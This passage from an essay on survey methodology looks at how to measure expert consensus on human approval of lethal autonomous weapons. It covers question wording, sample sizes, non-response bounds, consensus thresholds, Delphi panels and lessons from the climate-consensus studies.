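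The most useful comparisons would involve two features at once. For example, lawyers might insist on human approval when the target is a person but not when it is a missile, or officers might drop the requirement when only five seconds are available. A respondent who wants approval in every scenario, including the missile over open sea, believes it is always required. If a respondent drops the requirement whenever the machine is more accurate, their support for it probably rested on a prediction about technology.

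### One panel, three headlines

An invented panel of 100 specialists shows why it matters which statement a survey asks experts to judge. Thirty want a person to approve every engagement, 45 want human approval only where people are the targets, 20 want only limits on how forces use the weapons, and five want nothing beyond existing law.

| Panel member's view | Number | "Humans must control lethal force" | "A human must approve each attack on people" | "A human must approve every engagement" |
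|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every engagement | 30 | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| Approval only where people are targets | 45 | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Only limits on use | 20 | Agree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Nothing beyond present law | 5 | Disagree | Disagree | Disagree |
| Total agreeing | 100 | 95 | 75 | 30 |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 95 per cent of the experts on the panel believe humans must control lethal force, and an arms manufacturer that 70 per cent of the same experts reject a rule that a human must approve every engagement. Readers would probably think that one of them was lying or that opinion had changed between two surveys, even though the panel's views had stayed the same.

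Even the figure of 95 may be misleading, because it depends on the last five disagreeing with the first statement. They might believe, as the International Committee of the Red Cross does, that present law already requires human control over a weapon's effects. They would then agree with the statement, and the panel would appear unanimous even though the dispute over approval was unresolved.

### How many people to ask

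The size of the survey depends on how precise the result has to be. For a simple random sample from a large population, the number of answers needed is

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

If about 80 per cent of a profession agreed, a survey would need 246 answers to measure that share to within 5 percentage points. The calculation is 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. Five professions would need 1,230 answers, or 8,200 invitations if 15 per cent of people responded. If opinion were evenly split, the same precision would take 385 answers per profession.

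A sample of 246 people per profession is enough to estimate each profession's view but not to detect small effects of wording. In the test of the slogan, each half of a profession's sample would have 123 people, and the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Combining all five professions would put 615 people in each half and reduce the margin to about 4.5 points.

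In a small field, a survey may get too few responses. If only 500 lawyers in the world met the definition of a specialist, about 165 answers would give the same 5-point precision, because they would cover a third of the field. But a 15 per cent response rate would produce only 75, so personal invitations and payment for everyone's time would help more than a longer mailing list.

### What the people who don't answer could change

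The margin of error covers only the luck of a random draw. It assumes that the people who answer resemble those who don't. Without that assumption, a survey can establish only a range. Let r be the response rate and p the share of respondents who agree. If everyone who did not answer disagrees, the share who agree among all those invited is rp. If everyone who did not answer agrees, it is

rp + (1 − r)

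In the survey Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, the response rate (r) was 0.17, and 58 per cent of those who saw the question strongly opposed research on lethal autonomous weapons. The share of everyone invited who strongly opposed it could therefore be anywhere from about 10 per cent (0.17 × 0.58), if no non-respondents did, to about 93 per cent, if they all did. Adding those who somewhat opposed the research raises the 58 per cent to 74 per cent and makes the range 13 to 96 per cent. These figures treat the people who saw the question as a fair sample of all respondents, which is reasonable because the question was randomly assigned.

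Non-respondents are very unlikely to all share one opinion, so it is more useful to ask how different from respondents they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Opposition would fall below half of the researchers contacted only if fewer than 45 per cent of non-respondents were opposed, compared with 74 per cent of respondents. A gap that large seems unlikely, especially as the questionnaire also covered forecasts of AI progress, publication rules and migration, and many people probably answered for reasons unrelated to weapons. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most of these researchers opposed the work in 2019. It would be much less safe to conclude that 80 per cent did, because that would require more than 81 per cent of non-respondents to have been opposed.

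Inviting more people would not narrow the range, because its width depends only on the response rate. Even if 95 per cent of respondents agreed with a statement, about 84 per cent of those invited would have to respond to establish that at least 80 per cent of everyone invited agreed.

A cheaper remedy is to persistently follow up a random sample of the non-respondents, perhaps by telephone with only two or three questions. If 15 per cent answered the original survey and 70 per cent of the follow-up sample then responded, the views of about 26 per cent of the population would remain unknown, compared with 85 per cent before, though the small follow-up sample would add some random error. The invitation should also describe the survey as being about military technology, without mentioning killer robots, so that people with strong views on them are not the first to reply.

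### Setting the threshold in advance

No fixed percentage turns a majority into a consensus. The invented panel's 75 votes for requiring human approval of each attack on people would meet a threshold of two thirds or three quarters, but not one of 80 per cent. If the organisers chose the threshold after seeing the results, they could call the same votes a consensus or a dispute. They should publish the threshold beforehand, with the exact statement it applies to. Zhang et al. and Jungherr et al. both preregistered their analyses, so the practice is familiar in this field.

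A demanding rule might require at least 80 per cent agreement in each of the five professions. A result of exactly 80 per cent from 246 people would not be convincing, because the true figure could easily be 76. The result would have to be about 85 per cent for the whole margin of error to be above 80. A survey could reasonably use a lower threshold if its organisers called the result a large majority rather than a consensus.

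The rule must also cover people who are unsure. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 62 per cent were opposed, 21 per cent were in favour and 17 per cent were not sure. Human Rights Watch also reported that 75 per cent of those with a firm opinion were opposed. Both figures for opposition are correct, but the second is 13 points higher because it leaves out the undecided. Experts are often unsure after careful thought, so a survey of them should keep the undecided in the total.

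Some organisers might prefer a Delphi panel, a method that researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. A group of experts answers a set of questions anonymously, sees a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answers again, often over several rounds. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to disagree with a famous one. Panellists can also discover from the summaries that they were using "control" in different senses, which an ordinary survey would record as a disagreement.

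A Delphi panel encourages agreement as well as measuring it. Members who see that they are outliers may move towards the middle because they have heard a good argument, or because they are tired of explaining themselves. Panels are also usually small, and the organisers choose the members, so 90 per cent agreement among 30 people in the final round would be weak evidence of what the wider professions believe. The method would work better before a large survey, to find wordings that lawyers and engineers understand in the same way. If organisers publish a panel's conclusions, they should include the first-round answers and the reasons people gave for changing them.

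### Lessons from measuring the climate consensus

The best-known attempt to measure expert agreement comes from climate science. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), by John Cook and co-authors, classified the abstracts of 11,944 papers published between 1991 and 2011. About two thirds took no position on whether humans are causing global warming, and 97 per cent of the rest agreed that they are. Cook and his co-authors also asked scientists to rate their own papers, and 97 per cent of the papers rated as taking a position endorsed human-caused warming.

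Critics attacked the definition and the counting. David Legates and co-authors argued in 2015 that only 41 of the abstracts, or 0.3 per cent of those examined, explicitly stated that humans had caused most of the warming since 1950. The economist Richard Tol questioned the choice of papers and the consistency of the volunteers who classified them, but accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports the view that humans are causing warming.

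The figure of 0.3 per cent is a poor measure of scientific opinion because it counts every abstract that doesn't quantify the human share as a failure to agree, and scientists seldom restate what their colleagues take for granted. In 2016 Cook, with the leaders of several other consensus studies, compared results from different methods and found agreement of between 90 and 100 per cent among publishing climate scientists. This support from separate studies is more persuasive than the exact figure of 97 per cent.

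The dispute shows why a survey must precisely define the claim it tests. "Humans cause warming" and "humans cause most of the warming" differ in much the same way as "humans must control weapons" and "humans must approve each strike". The dispute also shows how much a survey's result depends on how it treats silence. There is good reason to read silence as acceptance in climate science, but not in weapons research, where an engineer who publishes a method for recognising tanks without mentioning human approval may support requiring it, oppose requiring it or never have considered the question.

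Counting papers would work badly for autonomous weapons because it would count prolific writers many times and leave out most serving officers. A direct survey avoids both problems, but its results should still be checked against another method, as the climate researchers did, for example by comparing respondents' answers with their published work.

### Is agreement about values like agreement about facts?

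Climate scientists' agreement carries authority largely because they study the same physical world with different instruments and methods, so they would probably notice if they were wrong. Some questions about autonomous weapons can be checked in the same way. If nearly all machine vision specialists agree that current software confuses tractors with tanks in smoke, a government would be foolish to ignore them, and anyone who doubts the claim can test it.

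There is no comparable test for agreement that it is wrong for a machine to choose whom to kill. If 95 per cent of machine-learning researchers held this view, it might be because the view is true, or because they have similar educations and distrust the same armies. Ethicists have a stronger claim to authority here, since people who have studied the arguments for years are less likely to overlook an objection or contradict themselves. But philosophers trained in the same arguments still disagree about whether consequences alone make an act right, so training does not reliably produce agreement.

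Law falls somewhere in between. Lawyers who agree on what a treaty requires are interpreting texts and state practice that others can check. Their opinion also has a modest formal role, because the International Court of Justice may consult the writings of leading scholars to determine the rules of international law. But states make those rules, so even unanimous law professors can't create a duty for a human to approve each strike.

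One legal argument may depend more on public opinion than on expert opinion. The Martens clause, part of the law of war since 1899, refers to the "dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Campaigners have cited polls as evidence that autonomous weapons offend that conscience. Carpenter argued that such polls should measure what people find moral, not what they would accept out of expediency, while Horowitz thought that claims to speak for humanity should have to meet a high standard. Lawyers interpret the clause in different ways, but if public conscience has legal weight, an expert's moral view counts no more than anyone else's.

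Many opinions on human approval combine a value with a prediction, and a survey can partly separate them with a follow-up question. It could ask the 75 members of the invented panel who want human approval of each attack on people whether they would still want it if independent trials showed that the machine made half as many mistakes as soldiers. If 60 would drop the requirement, most of the agreement rests on a belief about present technology. Engineers have real authority on that subject, though later tests could prove them wrong. If only five would drop it, the result mainly shows what the other 70 value. A defence minister with different values might still learn from their arguments, but their number would give her little reason to change her mind.
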